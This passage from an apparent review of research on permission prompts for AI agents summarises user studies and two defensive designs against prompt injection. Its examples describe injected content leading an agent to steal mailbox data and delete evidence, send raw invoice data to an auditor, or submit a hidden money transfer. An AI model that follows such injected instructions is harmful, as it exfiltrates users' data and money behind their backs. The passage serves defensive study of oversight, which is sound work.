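Apart from the experiment with planted commands, the evidence on approving without reading is self-reported. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 per cent of software practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. But more than three-quarters said they checked more carefully when the agent asked to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when the request was unexpected. Skimming can therefore save attention for the requests that matter, though it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

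Claude Code users often grant lasting access. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, which gives instructions directly to the computer. This doesn't show how many granted more access than they needed, since someone who runs the same test twenty times a day has a good reason not to approve it each time. Measuring that would require checking whether people still needed the access after the task that prompted it.

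Companies could measure unnecessary logins by counting tasks that ran in a logged-in profile but never used an account. The count would be rough, since a user may not know beforehand whether a site will require a login. Trust in sites where strangers can post is harder to measure, because a user who allows a forum may understand the risk and accept it for the convenience. An experiment could offer people a choice between sites that differ only in who can post there.

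### Noticing when something is wrong

The closest evidence on text written by strangers comes from *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether people notice that an attacker has compromised their agent. The researchers gave 303 participants realistic tasks in nine scenarios, such as choosing a job candidate or managing a mailbox, without telling them to look for attacks. In the email scenario, a malicious message could make the agent steal information and delete the evidence.

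Participants who saw only a general disclaimer noticed a risk in 8.6 per cent of cases and correctly identified the attack in 2.7 per cent. Alerts that interrupted the task raised these rates to 25.0 and 17.2 per cent. The improvement depended on how easily people could check the agent's work. The alerts raised the share who noticed a risk from 9.8 to 50 per cent when the agent searched for information, but only from 9.3 to 15 per cent for email, because deciding whether a message is authentic takes more effort.

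People who felt sure that they could spot AI risks did no better than others. Those who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants completed eight tasks themselves and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on eight others, on websites designed to manipulate visitors. They watched a video of the agent and could pause it where Operator would have asked for confirmation. Letting the video continue counted as approval. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

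If people miss attacks mainly because checking takes too much work, a better prompt could reduce that work. Researchers have recently tested two prompts designed to do this.

### Showing what an action would lead to

Hossain and colleagues address a problem that users can't detect from ordinary permission prompts. In their example, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so even a careful user could easily approve a transfer that their original request ruled out.

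Their design, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts the missing facts in the prompt. It repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. A short statement explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The user can open the recorded steps behind this statement. The information comes from separate software that tracks which files the agent used to make other files, so a misled agent can't supply its own account.

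The researchers tested four prompts on 80 volunteers, with 20 people for each prompt. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, original restriction and full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
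| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts, the complete history and the ledger, contained the same facts, but the ledger organised them around the consequence. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the history, but the 95 per cent interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may therefore be no better at preventing unsafe approvals, although people decided faster with it. When the violation depended on a connection across several steps, each prompt led to seven unsafe approvals out of 30.

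Half the requests in the test were unsafe, which would be very unusual in real use. If 10 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did in the study, the ledger would prevent about three more unsafe approvals than a short description. It would also lead to about 58 more refusals of legitimate requests and add nearly five hours of reading. People who rarely saw an unsafe request would probably read faster and refuse less, so the ledger would add less reading time and block fewer legitimate requests, but it would also prevent fewer unsafe approvals.

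This makes the ledger more suitable for a few serious actions than for every step. Its tracking software can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents, blocking reduced malicious runs that caused unauthorised effects from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer legitimate runs out of 120. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing, the software caught fewer of the violations that built up over several steps, and blocking every uncertain case meant that only 76.7 per cent of legitimate work was completed.

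### Showing what the browser is about to do

A prompt can also mislead a user by describing the wrong action. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, give the example of a bank page where a button labelled "Save draft" submits a hidden form that transfers 5,000 to an attacker. If the agent copies that label into its prompt, even a user who reads every word may approve the transfer, believing it only saves a draft.

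The Verifiable Action Card takes its information from the action itself. It works in four steps:

1. Before the agent submits something, ordinary code reads the form behind the button, including the destination, recipient, amount and any file.
2. The code compares these details with the user's request. It marks the action as high-risk if the user didn't mention the recipient or amount, or if the request contained nothing that called for a submission.
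3. A card with the real details appears in the browser's own interface, where the web page can't change it. "Deny" is the default.
4. If the user approves, the code checks the recipient and amount again as the browser sends the request. It cancels the action if the page has changed them in the meantime.

Irshad and colleagues built the card into a working browser and tested it with five AI models on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. Without any confirmation, 78 per cent of attacks succeeded. With an ordinary confirmation prompt, 72 per cent succeeded, and with the card, none did. The agents completed 78 per cent of legitimate tasks with the card and 80 per cent without it.

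However, a fixed rule stood in for real users, and with the card it denied every action marked as high-risk. The zero therefore shows that the card flagged every attack that reached it, but not that a person would have stopped them. Yan's participants also saw accurate descriptions, and those asked to approve every action still allowed 40 per cent of the overreach. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best prompt.

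The card's risk rating could also flag ordinary actions so often that users start approving them automatically. In the legitimate tests with an outside recipient or a payment, the user's request already included the recipient or amount. But someone who asks an agent to "reply to the seller" about a late parcel doesn't normally type the seller's address, so the card might mark an ordinary reply as high-risk. The rules for detecting a submission also rely largely on web forms and submit buttons, so they might miss a "Send" button that runs a script instead.

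The two designs would reveal different parts of the same mistake. If an injected instruction made the agent attach an old invoice to that reply, the Verifiable Action Card should show the attachment and the real recipient. The ledger could also show where the file came from and that the user had asked the agent only to pass on a delivery date. Nobody has yet tested the two together, or tested either one with people who use a browsing agent every day and rarely encounter an attack.
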